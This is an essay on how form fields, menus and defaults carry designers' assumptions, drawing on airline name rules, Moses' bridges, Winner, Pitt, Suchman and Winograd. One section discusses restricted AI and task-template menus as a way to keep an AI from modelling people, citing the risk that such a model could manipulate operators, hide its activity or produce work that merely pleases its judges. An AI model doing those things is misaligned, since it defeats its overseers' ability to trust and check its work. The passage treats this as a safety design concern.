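# Values embedded in interface design and menus of permitted choices

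## How a menu limits a request, and why some AI designs use one

People often make requests of organisations and machines by filling in a form. A form is divided into *form fields*, each of which accepts only one kind of entry, such as a date, a number or an item from a list. A fixed list from which the user must choose is a *menu*. The author of a menu decides in advance what anyone can ask for through it, usually without meeting the people who will use it. Scholars in science and technology studies, design research and survey methodology have examined the assumptions about users built into menus, and whether menus change what users ask for. The same questions arise in AI safety because some researchers want to build AI systems that know very little about people, and a menu seems like a clean way to instruct such a system.

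### One booking form, field by field

A flight booking page usually has a menu of titles, a box for the first name and a box for the last name.

Qantas' *Your Customer's Name*, a guide for travel agents, tells them always to include a title and to check their booking software for the titles it permits. Requiring a title from a fixed menu assumes that every passenger has one and that one is enough. W3C, which sets standards for the web, notes in its guidance on personal names that some people do not expect to use titles at all, while a letter to a German academic may have to begin with Herr Professor Doktor Schmidt. A required choice among Mr, Mrs and Ms also makes women, but not men, decide whether to reveal that they are married. If the field is meant to record the passenger's sex, W3C suggests that the designer could ask for that directly.

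The last-name box causes more trouble. Under the rules in Air Canada's *Surname and Given Name*, a passenger cannot get a ticket without a surname of at least two letters. This presupposes a family name separate from the given name. Icelanders do not have family names in this sense, since the second part of an Icelandic name shows whose son or daughter the person is. Many people in parts of southern India, Malaysia and Indonesia have only a given name. W3C reports that such users type "." or "Mr." to get past a required surname box.

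Airlines have made that trick official procedure. British Airways' *How do I enter my name on ba.com* tells a passenger with only a given name to enter it in the last-name box and type "Mr" or "Mrs" in the first-name box. When supplying passport details later, the same passenger types "FNU", for "first name unknown", although the given name is the passenger's only name. Etihad's *Name format guidelines* tell passengers to enter their names exactly as shown in the passport, but also to write a one-letter surname twice, replace hyphens and apostrophes with spaces, and leave out anything that does not fit into 57 characters.

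A passenger who guesses wrong about how to enter a name on a booking form can lose the flight. *The $1,863 mistake*, an article from the American consumer group Elliott Advocacy, describes what happened to Saurabh Kumar, whose passport has both words in the given-name field and a blank surname field. The travel site Expedia would not let him continue without a last name, so he entered Saurabh as the first name and Kumar as the last, which had worked on an earlier trip. Porter Airlines staff in Toronto refused him a boarding pass because the ticket and passport did not match, and said that only Qatar Airways, which had issued the ticket, could authorise a correction. Kumar paid $1,863 for a one-way replacement, more than the $1,497 he had paid for the original return ticket. Passengers cannot learn the rules for missing names from an empty text box, and those rules vary. Elliott Advocacy gives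 "LNU", for "last name unknown", as the usual code for a missing surname, but Etihad forbids it. Air Canada warns that the United Arab Emirates does not accept "FNU" and, with exceptions such as residents, does not admit travellers whose documents show a single name.

Rewording the form would not have been enough to help Kumar, because the database behind a form has a *schema*, a structure that defines which categories it can store. If the schema requires a surname, something has to go in that field however the form is worded. Kumar's booking also had to pass between several companies' systems, and the names had to match at every step. W3C warns designers who adapt their forms to each country that the answers may still end up in one central database, which must then represent all the naming customs the separate forms handled.

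Designers who know their list is incomplete often add a *residual category*, an option such as "other" that covers whatever the list leaves out. Horsman (2015), in *The Argument for Free-Form Input*, criticised Google's registration form for offering "Female", "Male" and "Other", arguing that the third option marks everyone who picks it as a departure from a norm. Horsman would replace the list with a text box that users may fill in as they like or leave empty. Another objection is that an entry of "other" records that the list did not fit the user, but not what would have fitted.

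### Four decisions made before the user arrives

The designer decides which options exist. Until October 2025, the US border authority's system for airline passenger data accepted an "X" in the field for sex without returning an error, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. From 14 October it accepted only "M" and "F". The University of Michigan's booking service takes the marker from personnel records, according to the university's *Customs and Border Protection is requiring binary sex indicators for international travel*, so staff travelling on university business do not choose it themselves. The officials who removed the option had not designed any airline's website. A booking page could still offer "X", but the border authority's system would reject the entry.

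The designer also decides what to call the options and where to put them. AGCM's *Antitrust fines Ryanair and Easyjet for more than a million euro*, a 2014 press release from the Italian competition authority, describes an extreme case. Ryanair's customers could decline travel insurance, but to do so they had to open the menu for country of residence and select "refuse insurance", which on the Italian site stood between the Netherlands and Norway. The option existed, and the label on the list gave nobody a reason to look for it there. (Ryanair's fine of €850,000 covered other practices as well, among them a fee for a certificate that customers needed in order to claim a refund.)

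A third decision concerns the *default*, the value that applies when the user changes nothing. The booking site ebookers.com added cancellation insurance to the running total automatically and explained at the bottom of the page how to reject it. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment in Case C-112/11* (2012) that a seller may offer such insurance only if the customer actively opts in, reasoning that the law should keep customers from being led into buying extras they had not expressly chosen. The judgment does not include a count of how many customers had kept the insurance because it was already there.

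Users can see a menu's options, labels and presets on the screen, but not the meaning that the software attaches to a choice. In July 2020 a Tui flight left Birmingham for Majorca with a wrong load sheet, which the captain uses to work out the take-off settings. The Irish Times reported the investigators' explanation that programmers had written the reservation system in a country where "Miss" means a child and "Ms" an adult woman. The software therefore gave 38 passengers a child's standard weight of 35 kg instead of the correct 69 kg, understating their combined weight by nearly 1,300 kg. The investigators called it a serious incident, though the thrust used was only marginally too low and the aircraft was never unsafe. The women had chosen a correct title from a list with nothing visibly wrong with it.

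### Restricted AI and human models

A *restricted AI* is an AI confined by design to one technical domain, with little or no knowledge of people. Work on confining AI to one domain is well under way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats autonomy, generality and intelligence as three properties that are most dangerous in combination, and lists research on limiting each of them. Its example of a system with high intelligence and no breadth is AlphaFold, which works only on protein folding. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), developers make a system narrow by training it on a limited dataset for one task or by distilling it from a more general model. They can then limit the actions open to it, for instance to running a drug-discovery robot. Some risk remains, including that several narrow systems collude.

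An AI with a narrow job may still need to know about people. A self-driving car, for example, has to predict what pedestrians will do. In a stricter design, which safety researchers call STEM AI, developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would inspect its internal workings to check that it considers nothing else. Developers can already keep some knowledge out of a model. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data and trained models from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33 per cent relative to the chance baseline, and the models kept their useful capabilities. Filtering out information about people would be much harder, because almost everything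 people write contains some, and a filter strict enough to remove it would remove most of the text.

Some AI designs use a menu to keep out a *human model*, which is information inside an AI that lets it predict what people prefer, approve of or do. Some safety researchers want an AI without one because it would be poorly equipped to fool anyone. People judge an AI's work partly by whether it looks good to them. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argue in *Thoughts on Human Models* that a system that knows what people approve of may produce work that pleases its judges but fails at its purpose. They argue that approval is better evidence of sound work when the system knows only its subject. An AI that knew nothing about people would also find it harder to manipulate its operators or hide its activity from them. And if its programmers made a mistake, the resulting misbehaviour would be less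 likely to involve the things people care about most.

Such an AI still needs instructions, and the usual ways of giving them (plain language, ratings, demonstrations) all supply information about people. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge this difficulty and say that people, or systems that do not model people, must translate each useful task into a precise one that makes no reference to human wishes. A menu of *task templates* appears to meet this requirement. Each template is a ready-made request with fixed wording, a fixed success criterion and blanks for the user to fill in. People do the translation once, when they write the templates, and the AI receives only a template and the values the user entered.

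Suppose a town wants a footbridge. In free text, an official might write that the bridge should open before the school year starts, that the neighbours complained about the last one, and that the mayor likes arches. An AI that reads this learns that children matter here, that people object to some structures, and that one person's taste can decide a design. A template might instead read "Design a bridge that spans __ metres and carries a load of __, using the least possible material." The official fills in two numbers, and the request tells the AI nothing about the mayor or the neighbours.

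When the blanks in a template are menus, they limit how much information a user can supply. A choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so one pick from a list of sixteen carries at most 4 bits, and ten such picks carry at most 40. A text box of unlimited length has no such limit. These figures count only the information in the user's choices and assume the recipient already has the list. The list is also an input, as are its labels, defaults and success criteria, and people wrote all of them. In the bridge template, somebody decided that the best bridge is the one that uses the least material, and left no blank for noise or appearance.

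### Three separate claims

Whether a menu would keep human assumptions away from a restricted AI depends on three claims that are easy to run together.

One claim is that a menu reflects the assumptions its designers made about users. The evidence for this is the menu itself and the record of who wrote it and why. Tui's software is an example. It followed a local convention about the word "Miss", and that convention affected a load sheet without anyone having to intend it. But the case gives no reason to think that any of the 38 women asked for something other than what she wanted, since each booked a seat and got it.

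Examining a menu cannot show whether it changes what users ask for. That requires comparing people who saw one list with similar people who saw another list, or none. A vivid case can mislead, as when Expedia's form changed what Kumar typed but not his request, which was to fly to Delhi. The ebookers default is a more likely example, since a customer may have left with insurance she would never have picked. Showing that this happened, and how often, would require counting the buyers with and without the default.

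The remaining claim is that an AI can learn something about people from the menu. This can be true or false independently of the other claims. A list of steel grades might reflect its author's mistaken ideas about what engineers need and push them towards the wrong steel, while giving an AI almost nothing from which to predict human behaviour. A menu for tuning a website might match its users' wishes perfectly and alter no request, but if one of its options is "keep visitors on the page for longer", an AI that works from it learns that people have attention and that somebody wants to hold it.

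## Arguments for and against values in artefacts

Many philosophers of technology hold that a designed object can itself have an *embedded value*, which it promotes or presupposes in normal use, whether or not anyone intended this. This claim is stronger than saying that a menu reflects its designers' assumptions, which may mean only that the designers had some. Opponents reply that only people have values, and that talk of values in objects is a figure of speech. The dispute developed around bridges, guns and farm machines, but most of the arguments also apply to drop-down lists.

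### Winner's two claims

In his essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980, revised 1986), the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that the design of a particular object can settle a dispute in a community. He also argued that some technologies require, or at least strongly favour, a certain arrangement of power, however people design the details.

Winner's best-known example of a design that settled an issue is the roughly two hundred low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, east of New York City. Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s, built these roads for recreation and commuting by car. Some of the bridges cleared the kerb by only nine feet, while buses were twelve feet tall. Winner wrote that Moses had specified low bridges to keep buses off the parkways, and with them the poor and black New Yorkers who relied on public transport.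 According to Winner, one result was that these groups had limited access to Jones Beach, Moses' celebrated public park.

The claim that artefacts embody values does not require anyone to have intended harm. Winner pointed out that American buses, buildings and pavements shut many disabled people out of public life, more through long neglect than through any wish to exclude them. He made the same point about the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s onwards. The machine cut the cost of harvesting by five to seven dollars a ton, but it cost more than $50,000, so only large growers could use it. Between the early 1960s and 1973 the number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 to about 600, although they produced more tomatoes. By the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Nobody had plotted this,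 and two people who studied the controversy expressly cleared the machine's developers of wanting it. Winner does not compare California with a region that went without the harvester, so other causes may also have reduced the number of growers.

Winner's clearest example of a technology that is political by nature is the atom bomb, which nobody can keep safely without a strict chain of command. He thought nuclear power came close. If power companies recycled plutonium as fuel, governments would have to guard it against theft, and Winner expected background checks, covert surveillance and wiretapping to follow. When he said that a technology "requires" a political arrangement, he meant practical necessity, as when people say that a ship at sea needs a captain. He also described a weaker version, in which a technology suits a political arrangement but doesn't require it. Advocates of solar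 power, for instance, argued that it suited local self-government without making it inevitable.

Arguments about menus mostly belong with those about the bridges and the harvester, because a designer can nearly always add an option, rename it or change the default. (The anthropologist Lucy Suchman adapted Winner's title for her attack on the categories in an email program.) But a closed list, unlike a text box, has one political requirement, because somebody must have the authority to close it. This is a weak form of necessity, since the authority could belong to a ministry, a software firm or the users themselves.

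### The bridge dispute

In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999), Bernward Joerges traced the bridge story to Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses and found that it rested on two interviews. Sidney Shapiro, one of Moses' engineers, told Caro that Moses had instructed him to build the bridges too low for buses. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, said he had measured one bridge with his arm and the next with a yardstick, and had concluded, without measuring the others, that Moses had built them all too low for buses. Koppelman told Caro this almost half a century after the parkways were planned, and Joerges knew of no earlier evidence of Moses' intentions.

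Joerges also argued that the low bridges made little difference. Parkway authorities throughout the United States already banned buses and lorries, with one apparent exception on the road from Washington to Mount Vernon, so Moses could hardly have admitted buses even if he had wanted to. Civil engineers told Joerges that raising the bridges would have cost a great deal for no good reason. Ordinary roads ran beside and across the parkways, and black New Yorkers could reach the Long Island beaches by many routes, so the low bridges cannot explain why Jones Beach stayed white. Joerges was not defending Moses, whom he called a "structural racist" and an "undemocratic scoundrel".

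In 2017 Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell University, compared the clearances of 20 original bridges on Moses' Southern State Parkway with those of 20 bridges on other parkways of the period, according to History News Network's *Fact Check*, an extract from a Washington Post investigation. Moses' bridges were substantially lower, usually by a foot or more according to Newsday's *Biden plan engenders debate over infrastructure and racism*. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* gives the eastbound average as 107.6 inches, just under nine feet, with four bridges below eight feet. Campanella had doubted the story but concluded that Shapiro was right.

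The measurements show that the bridges were unusually low, but not why. Kenneth Jackson, a historian at Columbia University, told the Post that Caro was wrong, and that Arnold Vollmer, the landscape architect in charge of designing the bridges, had attributed their height to cost. The evidence about motive therefore consists of two colleagues' conflicting recollections. The figures also raise a difficulty for the story, because if the bridges on the other parkways were only a foot or so higher, a twelve-foot bus would not have fitted under most of those either.

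Buses did run to Jones Beach, although some retellings have Moses cutting it off from them altogether. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, cites a 1937 timetable listing several daily bus routes from Flushing, in Queens. It adds that most of the people a low bridge would have kept out in those years were working-class whites. The timetable is still compatible with what Shapiro told Caro, that buses would have to use local roads, which made the trip long and discouraging.

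If the story is wrong, Winner loses his most vivid example, but his claim still has support from the harvester and the inaccessible buildings, which do not depend on what Moses wanted. In another case, the motive is documented. In the 1880s Cyrus McCormick II spent an estimated $500,000 on moulding machines for his Chicago reaper works that made worse castings at higher cost. He wanted to get rid of the skilled workers who had organised a union, and he abandoned the machines after three years, once the union was gone. Heyndels (2023) argues in *Technology and Neutrality* that the claim that artefacts *cannot* embody values covers every possible artefact, so a bridge that somebody could have built for Moses' alleged purpose refutes it as well as a real one would.

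The bus ban is the most useful part of the affair for studying menus, because raising the bridges lets no bus through if a rule already keeps buses off the road. An airline's booking page that offers only "M" and "F" is in the same position, since the US border authority accepts nothing else. Joerges concluded much more broadly that a building's physical form seldom controls anyone and that the real control lies in who has the right to use it. That goes too far for software, since Expedia's form stopped Saurabh Kumar from continuing without a surname and would have done so whatever rights he had.

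Philosophers still use the example of Moses' bridges. Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) analyse it using Hannah Arendt's political theory, then apply the same analysis to social media algorithms.

### The case for neutrality

The fullest defence of the *neutrality thesis*, which holds that artefacts do not contain values, comes from the American philosopher Joseph Pitt. Boaz Miller reconstructs his argument in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*. If artefacts contain values in any interesting sense, people must be able to find them by examining the artefacts, and Pitt argues that they cannot. He invites the reader to look at the drawings for one of Moses' bridges and point to the value. Someone who points to the clearance has pointed to a number, one of many in the drawings, like the depth of the roadbed. For Pitt, a value is a person's endorsement of a state of affairs, of a kind that moves the person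 to act, and concrete cannot endorse anything.

He also asks whose values an object is supposed to have. A university president may value a football stadium for its prestige, while a player may value it as a way into a professional career, and examining the building would not show whose values it has.

Pitt's most resilient argument is a fallback for when someone insists that a bridge contains values because its engineers had to weigh safety against cost. Pitt can agree and reply that every human decision involves such weighing, so the claim means only that people made decisions. The argument is also strong when applied to a menu of titles. Pitt can grant that the designers held old-fashioned views about marriage, that the choice among Mr, Mrs and Ms makes women disclose something men do not, and that this is unfair. Once a critic has said who decided what, and what happened to whom, it is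 hard to see what further fact the critic would add by saying that the list itself contains a value. Pitt adds that talking this way lets people excuse themselves by blaming the machine.

Costa and Andrade (2024), in *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts*, call this the best defence of neutrality before criticising it. Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi (2025), in *The Ethics of Technology*, reassess Pitt's dispute with fellow philosopher David Morrow.

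Miller disputes both steps. He objects that Pitt's definition of a value rules out values in objects from the start, since an object obviously cannot endorse anything. Miller prefers to define a value as any basis for ranking some states of affairs above others. He also argues that an object can contain values that people don't notice. For example, few passers-by realise that the bars dividing a park bench into single seats keep homeless people from lying down. Heyndels rejects this last argument because an attentive person could still find a value that most people overlook.

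Heyndels has a better reply, that Pitt describes the wrong thing. A bridge considered as a mass of stone has no values, but it also has no purpose, and nobody could call it a good or bad bridge. Describing it as a bridge requires saying what it is for. Functions are not mysterious, since biologists find out what a heart is for by ordinary research, and engineers do the same with machine parts. Some functions plainly involve values. The same holds for menus. A list of titles is neither complete nor incomplete as a string of characters, but it can be incomplete, for example by lacking "Dr", as a menu from which passengers must pick their own title.

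Miller answers the fallback charge of triviality by arguing that objects outlast the decisions behind them. In 2016 the US nuclear arsenal still depended on computers from the 1970s that used eight-inch floppy disks. Organisations hesitate to replace such systems because the people who understood them have left. A value built into a system can therefore keep having effects after everyone there has stopped holding it. Pitt could call this the long-delayed effect of an old decision, which makes the disagreement look partly verbal. It still matters in practice. If a database has room for only two titles because of a choice somebody made in 1985, the way to find the problem is to examine the schema, not to ask today's staff what they believe about marriage.

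Miller also argues that the claim of neutrality can itself serve as an excuse. Arms dealers say they merely supply neutral tools, and Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, presented himself as a technician who left politics to others.

### Whether someone must have intended the value

Philosophers who reject neutrality disagree about what puts a value into an object. Philip Brey (2009), in *Values in Technology and Disclosive Computer Ethics*, looks only at consequences. Defenders of neutrality point out that a hammer can drive nails, flatten dough or kill someone, and that these uses have no single effect in common. Brey replies that they don't need one, because what matters is an object's *central uses*, the common and accepted ones that keep people making it. Sheltering from the rain in a car is a peripheral use. Driving is a central one, and driving an ordinary petrol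 car uses fuel and releases greenhouse gases. An object has an embedded value if its central uses regularly help to realise that value, and an embedded disvalue if they regularly hinder it. Software that contains spyware harms privacy in all its typical uses, so harm to privacy is one of its embedded disvalues.

These are tendencies, and they depend on the setting. Brey imagines an overpass six feet high, which stops taller vehicles anywhere in the world. If it crosses the main road to an island, in a society where most white people own cars and most black people take the bus, it gives one racial group easy access to the island and denies it to the other. Brey's definition does not mention what the builder wanted.

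Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes hold that an artefact embodies a value only when its designers meant it to serve that value and the properties they gave it really do so. Their example, which Miller quotes, is a sea dike. Its function, protection from flooding, can hardly be separated from safety, whereas a knife's function, cutting, is separate from whatever good or harm people do with it. A dike built too low would not embody safety, despite its engineers' good intentions. Neither would a natural sandbank that happened to hold back the sea, because nobody designed it.

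Klenk (2021), in *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, objects that if values depend on intentions, people will often be unable to tell which values an object has, and those values can never change. Klenk proposes looking instead at *affordances*, the actions that an object makes more likely in given circumstances. Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, also finds accounts based on designed properties inadequate and turns to affordances.

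The history of the bridges supports Klenk's first complaint, since decades of research have not established what Moses intended. The requirement also excludes many of the cases that critics of menus care about most. Miller describes a camera from the computer maker HP that tracked a white woman's face but not a black man's, and nobody supposes that HP intended this. But van de Poel and Kroes can distinguish a purpose from a side effect, which Brey has trouble doing. Nearly everything people use helps some value and hinders another. On Brey's definition, an ordinary car has speed, mobility, noise and pollution embedded in it, and a critic can pick whichever value suits the argument.

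### Scripts, configured users and sources of bias

Sociologists have described what designers build into objects without settling whether to call it a value. Madeleine Akrich, in *The De-Scription of Technical Objects* (1992), introduced the term *script* for the picture of users and their actions built into an object. Designers imagine people with certain skills, motives and surroundings, and make something that works for them. One of her cases was a solar lighting kit that French engineers designed for use in Africa. They gave it non-standard plugs to stop users tampering with it, but the plugs also made it hard for local electricians to adapt or repair. Akrich compared the users designers imagine with the real ones, who may reject the role designers give them. A passenger with no surname rejects that role by typing a full stop in the surname box.

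Steve Woolgar, in *Configuring the User* (1991), studied a company developing a personal computer and watched it test the machine on people. He argued that the company was defining who counted as a user and limiting what that person could do, as well as discovering what users were like. It did this through its tests, manuals, warning labels and sealed cases, a process he called *configuring the user*. British Airways does something similar when it tells a passenger with a single name to enter "Mr" as a first name. A researcher using Akrich's term would examine the form, while one using Woolgar's would examine the help pages, error messages and call-centre staff around it, which may do as much to shape what people enter.

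Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum asked a narrower question in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). As Brey reports their definition, a computer system is biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against certain individuals or groups. They traced such bias to three sources:

- *Preexisting bias* comes from attitudes and practices that were there before the system. The menu that asks women, but not men, about marriage is an example.
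- *Technical bias* comes from the limits of the machinery or from the way designers solve a technical problem. Brey mentions a database for matching organ donors with patients, which favours the patients on the first screen over those further down.
- *Emergent bias* appears after release, when the users or their circumstances differ from those the designers had in mind.

Tui's reservation system, which treated every "Miss" as a child, shows how Friedman and Nissenbaum's classification of bias works and where its limits are. The programmers followed a convention from their own country, and the problem arose when an airline used the software in another, so the source was emergent. But the result was a wrong load sheet for the whole aircraft, and it is not obvious that anyone suffered unfair discrimination, so under their definition this may have been an error rather than bias. Friedman later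 developed value-sensitive design, a method for addressing values while a system is still being designed.

### One drop-down list under each account

Suppose an employer's travel form offers five modes of travel (plane, train, coach, hire car and own car), with "plane" selected by default. The travel office may have chosen that default to save staff time. Alternatively, a programmer may have typed the options in no particular order and set no default, in which case the web browser selected "plane" because it came first. The form would look the same in both cases.

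| Account | The office chose "plane" to save staff time | The browser preselected the first item |
|---|---|---|
| Pitt | No value in the list; the office had one | No value in the list |
| Van de Poel and Kroes | Embodies saving time, if flying does save time on these trips | Embodies nothing through its default, because nobody intended one |
| Brey | Embeds harm to the climate, if ordinary use of the list regularly leads to more flying | The same |
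| Klenk | Bears on the same value, if the list makes flying likelier | The same |
| Akrich | Contains a script: a lone traveller who uses one kind of transport per trip | The same |
| Friedman and Nissenbaum | Biased only if it treats some staff unfairly; the source would be preexisting | Biased only on the same condition; the source would be technical |

Miller offers a test that falls between the accounts based on intention and those based on effects. An object embodies a value if it has a function that involves the value, if certain features of the object are necessary to perform that function well, and if nothing else reasonably justifies those features. The bars on a park bench arguably pass. The travel office's default might pass too, if there was no other good reason for it. The browser's default has a technical explanation, but it is debatable whether that justifies it, since the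 programmer could have started the list with a blank. Miller presents the test as sufficient but not necessary, so a list that fails it may still embody a value on other grounds.

To apply van de Poel and Kroes's account, an investigator needs both the minutes of the meeting at which the office chose the default and journey times. If the office's staff mostly travel between cities two hours apart by rail, flying may save no time, in which case the list would not embody the value the office meant it to serve. To apply Brey's account, the investigator needs booking records instead. If employees always know how they want to travel and readily change the default, the word "plane" at the top of the list has no tendency to promote anything. Heyndels allows values to enter through intended functions and through harmful unintended ones, so an investigator following that account would want both the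 minutes and the booking records.

The missing options are easier to judge than the default, because an investigator can identify them by reading the list. The list has no entry for a video call, so employees can only use it to request a journey. It also has no entry for an accessible taxi, so an employee who needs one has to pick something false or phone the office. The missing taxi option is the best candidate for bias in Friedman and Nissenbaum's sense, because it burdens only disabled staff.

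Pitt's answer does not depend on what the minutes and records contain. This makes it hard to refute and of little help to a travel office deciding what to list first.

None of these arguments can establish how much the list changes what people ask for. Brey's "tendency" and Klenk's "likelier" are matters of degree, but neither gives the size of the effect. Out of a thousand trips, the default might turn three train journeys into flights, or three hundred. A philosopher could say in either case that the list promotes flying, but a travel office trying to cut its emissions would change the list only in the second case. The office could measure the effect by giving half its staff the list with "plane" preselected and the other half the list with nothing selected, then comparing how many plane tickets each group requests.

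## The dispute over an email program that made users label their messages

The Coordinator, an office email program sold in the 1980s, made users choose what kind of message they were sending, such as a request or an offer, before they wrote it. Terry Winograd, a computer scientist at Stanford, had developed the theory behind the program with Fernando Flores of Action Technologies, the company that sold it. The program's designers published the theory behind its menus and admitted several of the program's drawbacks. In *Do Categories Have Politics?* (1993), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued that such labels served to discipline and control an organisation's workers. Winograd replied in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination* (1994) that large organisations cannot function without shared categories.

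### Labels for the program, text for the reader

Winograd and Flores took their categories from speech act theory, a branch of the philosophy of language. Winograd's *A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work* (1987) traces the theory to J. L. Austin's observation that people do many things with words besides stating facts. Saying "I pronounce you husband and wife", for example, can marry a couple, though the sentence is neither true nor false. John Searle later sorted speech acts into five kinds: statements, attempts to get the hearer to act, commitments to act, declarations that change the facts (as at a wedding), and expressions of feeling such as apologies. The Coordinator dealt mainly with attempts to get others to act and commitments to act, which Winograd called requests and promises for short. Flores, Graves and colleagues (1988) held in *Computer Systems and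 the Design of Organizational Interaction* that people coordinate their work through requests and promises in every period and culture.

Someone starting a new exchange chose "Request", "Offer" or "Declare an opening", the last of which began a looser discussion of possibilities. For a request, the program prompted for a recipient, a subject area and a short heading, and then displayed the question "What is your request?" The sender could type anything, because the program did not try to interpret the text. "Noon?" was enough between two people who often had lunch together. The sender could also enter up to three dates: one for an answer, one for completion and one for a reminder.

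Using the labels and dates, the program could list everything a user had promised to do and, separately, everything awaiting that user's reply. The lists differed because someone who received an offer had to reply to it but had not promised anything. Ordinary email programs could only link messages by conventions such as "Re:" in the subject line.

### One request, step by step

Winograd and Flores drew the "conversation for action" as a diagram in which circles are states of the conversation and arrows are speech acts by A, who makes a request, or B, who has to respond. If Anna asks Ben for the March sales figures for a meeting on Thursday, Anna is A and Ben is B. The program generated its menus from this diagram and showed users only the acts that could sensibly come next.

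1. Anna selects "Request" and types "March sales figures for the board?" She asks for an answer by Tuesday and the figures by Thursday.
2. Ben selects "Answer". His menu includes "Promise", "Counter-offer", "Decline" and, in case he has already done the work, "Report-completion". He selects "Counter-offer" and writes that he could manage Friday.
3. Anna can accept Friday, cancel her request or make a counter-offer of her own. She asks for the totals alone, by Thursday, and Ben again has the choices he had in step 2.
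4. Ben selects "Promise". The program writes "I promise to do as you request", and he sends this without adding a word.
5. "Decline" has now disappeared from Ben's menu. He can report completion, cancel his promise, or cancel it and make a new one.
6. On Thursday Ben reports completion, but Anna finds that one region is missing. She declines his report, which returns the conversation to the state it was in after his promise. Ben adds the region and reports again, Anna declares herself satisfied, and the program stops listing the conversation as open.

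None of these options lets Ben say that he will see what he can do. He could select "Commit-to-commit" to promise an answer by a certain date. He could also select "Free-form" and write whatever he liked, but this would leave the conversation where it was, with Anna still waiting for a response. "Free-form" was The Coordinator's residual category, like "other" on an official form.

Flores and colleagues admitted that the free-form option was not neutral. Because the sender could have chosen "Request", a reader might take a free-form message to mean that the sender was not asking for anything. It also became hard to make a tentative suggestion and see whether the other person took it up. They pointed out that glancing at one's watch while a visitor talks is socially different from saying "I request that you leave". The programmers who adapted The Coordinator for Italy were advised to avoid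 the Italian word for "request", on the grounds that only the government requests and other people "invite".

The designers also wanted to change how people thought. They expected that having to pick a label would make users ask themselves what they were trying to do. They also expected it to give users a "new common sense" about working together that would last away from the computer. Some critics called this "missionary software". Flores and colleagues answered that people would probably reject, ignore or subvert software that outsiders forced on them. The designers believed that the menu changed how people made requests, but they did not count how many requests it changed.

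### Suchman's argument

Suchman first questioned whether people's intentions come in units that anyone can label. Researchers who analyse recorded conversations had found that a speaker's meaning often takes shape through the hearer's response. Anna might tell Ben that the March figures would be interesting, and discover from his reaction whether she had asked for them. An outside analyst would struggle to classify her remark, a difficulty the Coordinator avoided by making speakers classify their own messages. To Suchman, this implied that office workers were careless about their commitments and needed a system to make those commitments explicit. She wrote that calling the difference between a request and a promise simple confuses a simple category with the complicated things people do under it. She compared this to training painters to use a scheme of primary colours.

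Suchman's political argument drew on a lecture by the sociologist Harvey Sacks about young people and cars. "Teenager" is a category that adults apply to the young. Some young drivers called themselves "hotrodders" instead, and they decided among themselves who qualified and what that required. Suchman concluded that categories can be used to control people, and that refusing an imposed category or inventing another is a form of resistance. She also drew on Michel Foucault's account of how eighteenth-century armies drilled soldiers' bodies, and described The Coordinator as a similar discipline applied to what people say. The program also kept a record that colleagues could later use to hold each other to account, much like a bookkeeper's ledger in her comparison.

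In the journal version of the paper, Suchman (1994) softened some of the 1993 wording but kept the same conclusion. She changed her description of systems of categories from "used to discipline" people to "used to organize" them.

Suchman also found a contradiction in the designers' claims. They promised to bring order to a "panicked, confused atmosphere", yet reported that the program worked best where people were already sure of their position and authority. She concluded that the program helped to reproduce an established order. Her conclusion gets some support from Flores and colleagues, who wrote that users needed to know which requests they could decline without suffering for it. An employee who cannot safely refuse the boss cannot really choose "Decline" from the menu, and can no longer give a vague reply instead.

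### Winograd's reply

Winograd accepted the comparison with a ledger and used it in his own defence. His grandfather started a small business early in the twentieth century, paying for purchases out of his pocket and putting the takings back into it. This worked even with an employee or two. As the business grew, he needed written records, partly because the tax authorities wanted more than his memory. If every firm kept its books in its own way, nobody could match one firm's accounts against another's. Winograd argued that bookkeeping is a discipline that allows kinds of cooperation that would otherwise be impossible. He thought the same was true of requests and promises in a company with 10,000 employees around the world, who cannot rely on knowing each other.

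He also denied that the diagram was meant to capture everything in a conversation. Rudolf Laban's dance notation, he argued, does not prevent people from studying dance in other ways, and Mozart's music did not suffer from following the rules of tonal harmony. In his view, a scheme of categories needs only to be useful for some purpose. He added that computers can work only with fully specified categories, so objecting to all such schemes would mean objecting to building anything with computers.

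The bookkeeping argument shows that people who work at a distance need some shared categories, which Suchman did not deny. It justifies The Coordinator's dates and lists better than it justifies the labels. Labelling a hint "Request" turns it into a request, whereas writing "£50" in a ledger does not change the sum. Flores and colleagues themselves wrote that the label is part of the message's meaning. The comparison with dance has a similar weakness, because a dancer can move first and leave the notation to someone else, while a user of The Coordinator had to choose a category before writing.

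Winograd conceded three points that bring the two sides much closer than the tone of the exchange suggests. One was that explicit labels suit some work better than others. The technology had worked much better for managing engineering change orders (formal instructions to alter a product) in a large manufacturing division than for structuring researchers' dealings in a telecommunications laboratory. It had also worked well for hiring in large organisations, because law and company policy already required records of it. As a rule of thumb, he wrote, people are more likely to find labels an imposition if they have been using ordinary email, and to welcome them if they have been struggling with paper forms and inflexible software.

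Winograd also agreed that designers can represent people's work successfully only if those people take part. Action Technologies sold a graphical tool meant to let staff help describe their own procedures, although he acknowledged that this might not be participatory design in every sense.

His last concession was that believing any representation captures what matters to people is "a dangerous form of blindness". He had given an example in 1987, from Jens Kaasbøll's study of a Norwegian hospital ward. Someone had erased some medicines from a child's card only because he had spent a few days in intensive care, and a nurse explained that everyone knew he was going to get them anyway. A program that read the card literally would have got his treatment wrong.

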